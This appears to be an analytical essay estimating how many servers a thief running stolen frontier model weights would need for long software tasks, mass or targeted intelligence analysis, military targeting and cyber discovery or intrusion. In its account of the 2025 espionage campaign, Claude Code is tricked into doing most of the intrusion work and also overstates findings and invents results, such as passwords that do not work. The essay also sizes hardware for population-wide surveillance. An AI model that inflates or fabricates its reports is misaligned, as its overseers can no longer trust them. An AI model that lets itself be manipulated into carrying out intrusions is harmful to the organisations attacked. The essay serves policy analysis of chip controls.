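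In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, models rebuild existing software from scratch. AISI reports that one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. A billion tokens is about 2% of what the B300 server processes in a day. If the mix of input and output resembled SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions, the model wrote about five million of those tokens. At 68 tokens a second, one session could write that much in about 20 hours, plus the time its tools took to run.

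A small fleet could therefore handle dozens of week-long software tasks a day with V4 Pro, and considerably fewer with a larger model. The objection would hold only if tasks took hundreds of times more tokens than these and the extra tokens were useful.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests the second condition. The AISI researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with limits well above the usual ones. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was correct.

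| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

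Using about 600 times as many tokens raised the HealthBench score by a third of a point. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

Many of the failed runs did not use up their tokens. When the models got no feedback, at least 92% of the runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More servers would not have helped those runs, although a better-organised search might have.

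On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by only nine without it. Dividing the tokens among ten separate attempts raised the score from 42% to 61%, but a question counted as solved if any of the ten answers was right. A user without the answer key would still have to identify the right one.

Picking out a correct answer is easier for some tasks than for others. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof, so a user can generate 1,000 candidates and keep one that works. Models are imperfect at judging their own work when they can't run it. With eight attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' model produced at least one correct program for about 54% of the problems, but when it judged its own attempts, it selected a correct one for only about 48%. There is no quick test for a judgement about what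 a foreign government intends, so generating 1,000 answers to that question would mostly give the reader more plausible answers to choose from.

Ord also expects extra inference to help most when solutions are objectively verifiable. Ord expects it to help too with problems that people solve by slow, methodical reasoning, and with tasks that take people a long time. METR (2026) judges more generally that, on most tasks today, the returns to extra spending flatten sooner for agents than for people, though this could change.

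Where success keeps rising with more tokens, it rises slowly. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes average success as a straight line against the logarithm of the tokens in a single long run. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over four to five doublings, or about five points per doubling. A thief with half as many chips who halved the tokens spent on each task would lose about five points of success, while a company selling tokens to the public would lose half its sales if it had half as many chips.

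However, Jorgensen and colleagues found that successful runs on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. The average rises smoothly because this threshold differs from task to task. A thief who can't reach a task's threshold will probably fail however many short attempts they make, so a shortage of chips may rule out the hardest tasks while hardly affecting the rest.

Better weights can lower these thresholds. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range at about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's median cost, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't solve it at all. Ord's rule of thumb treats a tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training, so a model with a tenth of the training would need about 27 times as many tokens per task to catch up. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a factor of about ten on one test of reasoning over long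 documents, and warns that inference can substitute for training only within certain ranges. By either estimate, someone short of chips has more reason to steal a strong model than someone with plenty.

### Trading time for chips

A fleet too small to finish a job in one day may still finish it by running longer. The 100 tasks with a multiplier of 1,000 need 78 servers for one day, or ten servers for about eight days. Ord similarly notes in a footnote that a hundredfold increase in inference can mean either a hundredth as many copies of the model or copies that work a hundred times more slowly.

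This works for a fixed batch of tasks, but not for a steady flow. If 100 more of these tasks arrive every day, ten servers fall further behind, and the thief has to drop tasks or lower the multiplier.

A patient thief can also use fewer tokens. Parallel attempts finish sooner, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment sequential refinement solved more problems at every token budget they tested. Sequential refinement alone reached 55% with 500,000 tokens, which a session could write in about two hours at 68 tokens a second. Newer models also seem to gain less from parallel attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the newest models they tested did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run of the same total length.

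Limiting the length of each run also saves tokens. AISI and the security firm Irregular calculated the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the limit rises, this cost first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens increasingly go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. A thief could use trial tasks to find the limit with the lowest cost per success, then stop each run there and start again. For a task with a high threshold, that limit may be tens of millions of tokens.

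Waiting is not always practical, because a single session writing 68 tokens a second would need about 170 days to write a billion. To finish a task of that size sooner, the thief would have to spread it over many sessions, which works only if the task divides into parts or benefits from independent attempts. If it does, a B300 server running V4 Pro, which writes about 200 million new tokens a day in agent work, could finish it in five days, and ten servers could finish two such tasks a day. That rate would probably be enough for a weapons designer with a year to spend, but it would be of little use to a negotiator who needs 50 answers by morning.

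## Intelligence analysis: a few targets or a whole population

An intelligence service could use a stolen model to keep files on a few hundred people or sites, or to analyze everything a whole population writes and films. In the examples below, the population produces 5,000 times as much text as the few hundred targets. The deployment-scale argument is much more plausible for the whole population, but its plausibility still depends on what the service asks the model to do.

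### The steps of the work

Both jobs go through roughly the same steps. The service collects material, translates it, filters out what doesn't matter, links the rest to particular people and places, and assesses what it means.

Collecting intelligence mostly doesn't require a language model. The material comes from intercepted messages, stolen or purchased databases, cameras and satellites. Small specialised programs turn speech and scanned pages into text. A small language model is probably good enough to translate the gist of an ordinary message in a widely spoken language. It is more likely to fail on dialect, slang and deliberate code words, so an intelligence service following one general would want the best model it has.

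Filtering involves the most text and the easiest judgements. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The full story, carried by MyJoyOnline, reports that in one of them, researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write artificial training examples for a text classifier that monitors social media. Haiku, the smallest Claude model of its generation, was enough for this task, and it only had to write the examples once. The classifier could then sort any number of posts without it. A thief could likewise use a stolen model at low volume to train a small classifier that filters text at high volume.

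Ordinary database software can do most of the linking if the records share a phone number or an account name. A better model helps when they don't, for example when a nickname in one message has to be matched to a job title in another. A frontier model is most useful for assessment, which involves weighing contradictory sources, noticing what is missing, and judging what the target will probably do next. This work is hard, but an intelligence service only does it for material that has passed all the earlier steps.

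### Five hundred targets

Suppose a service follows 500 people and sites and collects 200,000 tokens of new material on each every day. That is about 150,000 words per target, probably far more than most targets generate. The total is 100 million tokens a day, which would take more than 800 analysts to read at the speed assumed earlier (six hours a day at 250 words a minute).

One of DeepSeek's prefill servers processed 6.4 billion input tokens a day in 2025, but a little over half of DeepSeek's input was already in the cache. Newly intercepted messages never are. On new text alone, the server would have processed about 2.8 billion tokens a day, so the 500 files would take just under 4% of its time.

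If an agent built each of the 500 files in 100 steps and reread an average of 100,000 tokens of history at each step, it would process five billion tokens in total. A server with eight B300s running V4 Pro can process about 48 billion such tokens a day, so the job would use about a tenth of its daily capacity.

Writing takes up more of the hardware. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and drafts for each target, it writes 25 million tokens a day. That is about 80% of what eight GB300s can write with Kimi K3, or slightly more than one H200 server can write with V4 Pro. A fleet of ten GB300 servers would have enough capacity left over to spend a thousand times as many tokens on each of five especially hard questions every day as it spends on a target.

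So targeted analysis is easily a low-volume use, and its value levels off early as computing power is added. The length of the target list depends mostly on how many people the service can recruit, arrest, attack or negotiate with, and more servers would not increase the number of people worth following. Extra chips could still allow deeper reasoning about each target, but the benefit might be small because judgements about intentions are so hard to check.

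### A hundred million people

If the service wanted to read everything that 100 million people write, it would have to process 500 billion tokens a day. This assumes 5,000 tokens (about 3,750 words) per person per day, which is more than most people write. At DeepSeek's 2025 rate, this would take about 80 servers, or about 180 without cache hits. The higher number is the better estimate because nearly all of the text is new.

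Bulk reading of text therefore needs fewer chips than people often assume. The 180 servers contain 1,440 accelerators, while DeepSeek used 2,048 to train V3, the model on which it built R1. A country that can train a respectable language model could use the same chips to read the daily messages of 100 million people. Covering China's 1.4 billion people at the same rate would take about 2,500 servers, a serious purchase but still only about 20,000 accelerators.

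A first pass wouldn't need a model as large as R1, either. The computation needed to read each token grows with the number of parameters it passes through, which is 37 billion in R1. A filter with four billion parameters would need roughly a ninth of the computation, or about 20 servers for the 500 billion tokens, and a filter with two billion could just about do the job on ten. But developers have published many models that small, so an intelligence service could do the first pass without stealing a model.

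These figures only cover reading. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each person, it writes 50 billion tokens a day, which would take about 39 of DeepSeek's decode servers. If it writes as much as it reads, it needs about 390. Newer and larger models can need far more servers. On GB300s running Kimi K3 at the speed NVIDIA measured, writing 50 billion tokens a day would take more than 1,500 servers, or fewer if replies could be slower.

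If a model processes one frame of video per second at 250 tokens per frame, a plausible round figure, a minute of video comes to 15,000 tokens, three times the person's daily text. A camera running all day produces about 22 million tokens, so one server could process video from about 130 cameras. The table uses DeepSeek's 2025 rates without cache hits and assumes a model that can process images as fast as R1 processed text.

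| Job | Tokens a day | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Read new material on 500 targets | 100 million read | 0.04 |
| Read the text of 100 million people | 500 billion read | 180 |
| The same, with 500 tokens of reasoning per person | plus 50 billion written | 220 |
| The same, with 5,000 tokens of reasoning per person | plus 500 billion written | 570 |
| The 570-server job, with a minute of video per person | plus 1.5 trillion read | 1,110 |
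| Watch one million cameras all day | 21.6 trillion read | 7,800 |

A sensible service would run a frontier model only on clips selected by small vision programs. These programs can pick out faces, number plates and crowds, and they can run on the camera itself. If they passed on one clip in a thousand, the million cameras would need about eight servers. But the service would miss anything in the discarded clips that only a better model could have detected.

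Some evidence suggests that computing capacity limits wide use in practice. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes a lack of computing infrastructure and energy in many parts of China as a bottleneck for AI in government services. Those services include much besides surveillance, but like surveillance, they must be available everywhere at once.

### Maven before language models

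The best-documented case of AI in targeting is Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The data company Palantir built the programme's main product, the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on a single map.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. The Corps' targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history.

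This is a hundredfold reduction in staff, but language models probably contributed little or nothing to it. The software that Probasco describes uses computer vision to mark possible targets in images, then passes each one electronically from analyst to commander to firing unit. The interviews ended in February 2024, nine months before Palantir announced that it was bringing Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. The reduction also comes from comparing exercises against practice targets with a real war, in which the enemy hides and shoots back.

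The older software had to handle images more than text. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models trained for this one purpose can do the first pass, though not always well. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the Corps' human analysts. Maven's success rate fell further outside deserts, which made up much of its training data.

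A thief who stole a frontier language model would get none of this. Probasco counts at least 21 companies that helped build the system, and judges that building it was probably more an organisational feat than a technical one.

### Language models in the Iran campaign

By 2026 the Maven Smart System included a language model. According to CSIS, the US military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, probably through Palantir's platforms, for planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations.

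The language model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English, search documents they have uploaded and build simple agents. A former chief technology officer for Maven said language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision software. He or she said they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, too. These tasks are forms of linking and assessment, while the vision models still do most of the filtering.

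It is unclear how much the language model contributed. An anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites, said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published a measurement that separates the two effects. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that the Maven system around Claude matters more to US targeting than Claude itself, and that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver. That seems right, given how much the Corps achieved without a language model.

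Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* goes further, calling Claude the "brain" behind the strikes and saying it ranks targets by strategic importance. The system does rank possible strikes, but CSIS attributes the ranking of aircraft and weapons to a recommendation algorithm, which it does not identify as a language model.

The number of targets in the campaign gives a rough idea of the hardware needed to analyze them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that the system helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, fewer than the 500 in the example above. If each target took ten million tokens of agent traffic, the campaign would have used 3.4 billion tokens a day, about 7% of what a B300 server running V4 Pro can process. The first day's 1,000 targets would have taken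 about a fifth of the server's daily capacity. The military will also have examined many possible targets that it didn't strike, but even if it examined ten for each one it struck, it would have needed less than one server on an average day.

The number of servers needed depends more on the number of users than on the number of targets. Harper reports that the system grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. At 230 sessions per server, 100,000 users would need about nine servers if 2% of them had a session open at the busiest moment, and more than 40 if 10% did. A thief copying the campaign's targeting work could manage with a small fleet, but one who wanted to give the model to every officer in a large army might need a larger one.

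In the same article, a senior Pentagon official names computing, meaning secure computing, as one of the department's biggest challenges. The department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and it also wants containers of servers near the front. The training and the containers are both much larger demands than running a finished model for a targeting staff, so the official's remark doesn't contradict these estimates.

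The Pentagon also changed models during the year, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that Maven had moved to other suppliers months earlier. Michael said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. This is a self-interested account from one side of a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly true, several frontier models could do this work, and a thief would not need to steal any particular one.

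### Chinese military use

Evidence about the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes mostly from purchasing notices, patents and academic papers. These sources reveal more about what the PLA wants than about what it does.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems that use public data to support strategic decisions, and others were for systems that support tactical decisions such as targeting. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes patents in which PLA inventors propose using generative AI to write reports from public sources, process satellite images and extract events from text. In one patent application, a state-owned defence institute proposes training a military language model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals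 and reports from human sources.

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. This is a small number for a portal that carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters, which saw the study early, could not verify all the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). One of the biggest contracts went to a company whose computing equipment mainly uses Huawei chips.

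Later notices are more specific about the hardware. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. The investigation cites a January notice for servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A May request named four Chinese model families and required all of them to run on an internal military network with no internet connection.

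This requirement helps explain why an intelligence service might want stolen weights even though it could open an account under a false name. It can't send its secrets to an American company's servers. According to MyJoyOnline, researchers at a PLA intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that ran entirely inside military networks. The Chinese model could learn from GPT-3.5 only what was in the summaries. With GPT-3.5's weights, the unit could have run GPT-3.5 itself on its own network.

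The same review includes papers on much smaller models. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video after losing contact with its operators. Other researchers ran a target-recognition model on field equipment during simulated operations at sea. A frontier model running on a rack of servers is no use for this work, except perhaps to help train the smaller models.

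PLA authors also disagree about how useful the models are. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations that describe uneven response times, results that are hard to reproduce on a strained network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. A stronger stolen model might make fewer of these mistakes, but it would not fix the network or the testing.

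### Limits other than chips

A model can analyse only the material that an intelligence service has collected. China already has a great deal. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US commission, Lohn (2026) mentions the theft of American government personnel files and of the credit agency Equifax's data on about half of all Americans, along with data that China buys from brokers or takes from telecommunications traffic. A criminal group or a smaller state would usually have much less, and a stolen model would not give it access to a foreign minister's phone.

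The data also has to be in one place. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that before software like Maven, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The version of Maven that Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS. For a service that has not connected its databases, a frontier model would mainly speed up the 3%. Vincent quotes a US official who can do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with Claude. The work took longer with the Pentagon's unclassified AI site because the site didn't allow agents or access to the official's inbox.

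Errors limit bulk analysis much more than targeted analysis. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million people are of real interest, and that a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about a million people, of whom 990 are of real interest. If an analyst spent five minutes on each person flagged, the service would need about 14,000 analysts to review them all in a day. Later days would take less work because the filter would flag many of the same people again.

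A stolen frontier model might help by taking a second look at each of the million. If it read 20,000 tokens and wrote 2,000 each time, this would take about nine servers at DeepSeek's rates. If it correctly cleared 99% of the false alarms, about 10,000 would remain, and a team of about 800 analysts could spend half an hour on each. So a small fleet could make a population-wide system considerably more useful, even though it couldn't run the whole system. But a model larger than R1 might need many more servers. With Kimi K3 on GB300s, the writing alone would take more than 60 servers at the speed NVIDIA measured.

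The assumption that the model would clear 99% of false alarms is also generous. A service seldom learns whether it was right to ignore someone, so it has little data to test the model against. With 500 targets, by contrast, analysts can read the model's sources and will notice many of its mistakes because they already know the targets. If 5% of the daily files contain a serious error, analysts have 25 files to correct each day.

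Checking takes time, and skipping it is tempting when the model produces files faster than people can read them. In Maven, people validate the labels that the vision software puts on images, and a target still has to pass through a chain of approval. Army leaders hoped the system would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, according to Probasco. One officer making all of those decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. The Soufan Center says accountability for AI-assisted targeting is unclear. A thief that cared less about killing the wrong people could move faster by checking less, but it would also waste weapons and miss some of its intended targets.

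Police forces also have trouble acting on what they learn. Cheung and Lau report that most Chinese police uses of DeepSeek were still pilots in 2025, that officers mainly used it for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and that local bureaus still relied heavily on manpower. A model might flag a thousand suspicious conversations a day for such a bureau, but officers would still have to follow them up in person.

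## Small cyber units: finding flaws and running intrusions

A government hacking unit does two kinds of work, discovery and operations, which depend on computing power in different ways. Discovery means finding a flaw that nobody has repaired in a program or in the mathematics of an encryption method. A single flaw in a common program can give access to every machine that runs it, and the finder can keep using it until somebody fixes it. Operations means breaking into a particular organisation's network and copying what is valuable. Each new victim takes more work, so ten times as many victims require roughly ten times as many tokens. Premise 1 of the deployment-scale argument, that value grows with the volume of use, is therefore much more plausible for operations than for discovery.

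### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website comes from its supposed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if they become large enough. The US standards agency NIST asked for such schemes in 2022. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of NIST's contest when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) revealed a serious weakness in it in July.

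Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness while working with one Anthropic researcher. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours, and Anthropic estimates that a paying customer would have paid about $100,000 for the same use. The researcher mostly advised the model on how to organise the work. He or she had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which HAWK is based.

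The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. The work of breaking a key still grows exponentially with the key's length, but the exponent is about half what experts had believed. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code should recover such a key in three hours and 42 minutes on one server with 96 ordinary processor cores. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key length would restore the original strength, but HAWK would then lose the efficiency that was its main attraction.

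Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack would not have let a spy impersonate anyone. The case mainly shows how much effort it takes to find such an attack. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, says the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. It adds that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography to be certain that no good attacks remain. A thief who ran a stolen model for long enough might therefore find others. The thief would need the model to find such an attack but not to use it, because the finished code runs on ordinary processors.

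### Converting the cost into servers

Anthropic gives no token count for the HAWK project, but a parallel project that also cost about $100,000 allows an estimate. In that project, Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by 200 to 800 times. It wrote one billion tokens, so each million written tokens cost about $100, including whatever the model read. If the HAWK project had the same balance of reading and writing, it also took about a billion written tokens.

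The number of servers is then:

*servers = cost ÷ price per million tokens ÷ days ÷ millions of tokens per server per day*

The first two terms give 1 billion tokens, which the fleet has to write in 60 hours (2.5 days), or 400 million tokens a day. The table uses the speeds of the servers described earlier.

| Server and model | Tokens written a day | Servers to finish in 60 hours | Days on one server |
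|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2025 decode server, R1 | 1.28 billion | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 8 Rubins, Kimi K3 | 890 million | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 8 B300s, V4 Pro | 200 million | 2 | 5 |
| 8 GB300s, Kimi K3 | 32 million | 13 | 31 |
| 8 H200s, V4 Pro | 19 million | 21 | 53 |

The model in the GB300 row is probably the closest in size to Anthropic's. At that speed, ten servers would take a little over three days to do what Anthropic did in two and a half days, and one server would take a month. Even ten H200 servers would finish in under a week if V4 Pro were a fair stand-in for the stolen model. Even a month would be an acceptable wait for a spy agency that hopes to read someone's messages for years.

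These numbers are probably too high. Writing 400 million tokens a day at 56 tokens a second per session would take more than 80 sessions running nonstop, but the agents must have spent some of the 60 hours waiting for calculations to finish. The model also wrote fewer tokens if reading accounted for more of the bill than assumed. The AES estimate is firmer because Anthropic reports the token count. A billion tokens over roughly a week is about 143 million a day, which would take four to five GB300 servers.

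However, the costs Anthropic published are for projects that worked, and a thief doesn't know in advance which system has a weakness. If nine out of ten searches found nothing, each success would take ten billion tokens, or about a month's work for ten GB300 servers. A state could still afford that.

The failure rate could be far higher than nine in ten for the systems a thief would most like to break. Anthropic later found practical attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, and small improvements to attacks on several more algorithms. None of these breaks a full cipher in use. According to Cryptography Engineering, more computing time alone probably won't break ciphers like AES, which their designers deliberately make messy and hard to untangle. If so, extra servers won't help the thief break them either.

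People's time to check results may run out before computing does. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the week-old AES attack was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A thief has less to check than a scientist who wants to know whether a theoretical speed-up is real, because the thief only needs attacks that work and can discard any that don't run.

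### Lattices and the weaknesses announced in December

In November 2026, Anthropic's models produced results closer to systems in use. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Like HAWK, both standards rely on lattices with a regular algebraic structure.

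In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers that reviewed the work describes the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial. With the other settings fixed, the running time grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), where *n* measures the size of each structured part of the lattice. Exponential growth, such as 2^*n*, is far faster. If *n* doubles from 256 to 512, 2^*n* grows by a factor of 2^256, while *n*^(log *n*) grows by a factor of only about 131,000 (using base-2 logarithms).

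That comparison leaves out the constants and the other settings, which are enormous in the real attack. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest keys in either standard. The new attack does best as *n* grows, but the standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more structured parts. CIRG still expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make any real system easier to break. Anthropic's three other papers strengthened the case for lattices without this structure, which are slower to use.

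A thief who had found this algorithm would have no machine to run it on. Neither Otto nor CIRG gives a cost for the work, so the number of servers it would need can't be estimated as it can for HAWK. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish how much effort they spend on each system they test, including those that resist attack. Those figures would also show outsiders the failure rate, which is missing from the HAWK estimate.

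On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that the new cryptographic standards don't share them. Even so, both companies are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies have also restricted access to the research.

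Neither company has published what the attacks can do, so outsiders can't judge how useful they would be to a spy. But the two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that such discoveries don't depend on luck in a single run. A state that made a similar discovery with a stolen model could keep it secret and exploit it until its targets changed their systems, which will take most organisations longer than it takes two rich AI companies. The value of the discovery wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of servers the state owned.

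### Searching software for flaws

Most hackers don't need to break the mathematics, because the programs around it contain plenty of mistakes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic staff searched widely used software for flaws, and gives the cost of several searches. The table converts these costs at the same $100 per million written tokens and assumes Kimi K3 on eight GB300s.

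| Work | Cost | Written tokens | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system | under $20,000 | 200 million | 6 days |
| Several hundred searches of FFmpeg, a video library | about $10,000 | 100 million | 3 days |
| A working attack from one known flaw | under $1,000 | 10 million | 8 hours |
| A harder attack that combines two known flaws | under $2,000 | 20 million | 15 hours |

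The OpenBSD searches found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the relevant cost is that of the whole search.

The token counts are again probably too high. The two attacks took half a day and under a day, and one session writing 56 tokens a second couldn't produce 10 or 20 million tokens in that time. Either several sessions were running at once or, more likely, much of the bill was for reading code.

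Even at these rates, ten servers could repeat the OpenBSD search every 15 hours, or nearly 600 times a year. Not every search would be as productive. In another test, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and in ten cases the model took complete control of a fully patched program's execution. If each run cost $20, as in the OpenBSD search, the test used about 1.4 billion tokens, and ten servers would need four or five days to repeat it.

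The work also requires fewer experts than it used to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test, which left out some of the browser's defences. Running Opus on more chips would have been a poor substitute for having the better model.

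Additional flaws are still useful as replacements, because each use of a flaw risks exposing it. But a second way into the same browser adds much less than the first, which already reaches the same people. In a year, a unit with a few dozen targets probably could not use all the flaws found by 600 searches.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented operation is one that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tricked Claude Code into helping it attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

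Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators picked the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as approving the move from studying a network to breaking into it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

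Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported. A stolen copy of the same model would have made the same mistakes.

Anthropic first wrote that the model had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The correction matters because the request rate determines whether the campaign could run on a small fleet.

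Anthropic published no token counts, so this estimate assumes that the hackers' requests were the size of the median one in SemiAnalysis's recordings of Claude Code (88,000 tokens in, 413 out) and peaked at five a second. At that peak, the campaign would have needed about 442,000 tokens a second. A server with eight B300s running V4 Pro processes about 556,000 a second, so the peak would have taken about 80% of its capacity.

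With Kimi K3 on GB300s, the limit is how fast the servers can generate text. Five replies a second require about 2,100 tokens a second, which would take five or six servers. At ten requests a second, the campaign would need about two B300 servers with the smaller model or 11 GB300 servers with Kimi K3. The uncorrected figure would have implied more than 300 B300 servers. A thief could therefore run a campaign of this size on a small fleet or one only slightly larger, and could use less hardware by attacking fewer organisations at a time.

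Anthropic noticed the group's activity and cut off its access by banning the accounts. A developer can't do this to a thief who is running stolen weights, although the victims can still notice the intrusion.

### More victims

The value of operations, unlike that of a discovery, can keep rising with the number of victims, especially for criminals who demand payment from each one. Attacking 10,000 organisations at once at the same intensity would take more than 250 B300 servers with V4 Pro, or nearly 2,000 GB300 servers with Kimi K3. A gang with ten servers would have to attack them in small groups, and would make money sooner if it had more chips. Chip controls would limit such a gang much as the deployment-scale argument predicts.

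The number of people a spy agency has also limits how many victims it can target. Based on the times in Anthropic's examples, one operator could supervise 18 to 30 tasks at once, not counting time spent checking false results. Ten B300 servers running V4 Pro could handle about 375 targets at the intensity of the 2025 campaign, which would require 13 to 21 operators on duty around the clock. The agency would also need people to use what the break-ins produced. Anthropic found signs that the group behind the 2025 campaign had handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

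*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also reports a low cost per attempt. It cites tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which a full attempt at a simulated company network cost about £65. No public model finished that exercise in March 2026, but newer models finished a comparable one in AISI's token-budget experiments. The centre also found that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Cheap attempts are more useful to a criminal who will target any poorly defended company than to an attacker trying to get into one well-defended ministry, where a noisy failure may warn the defenders.

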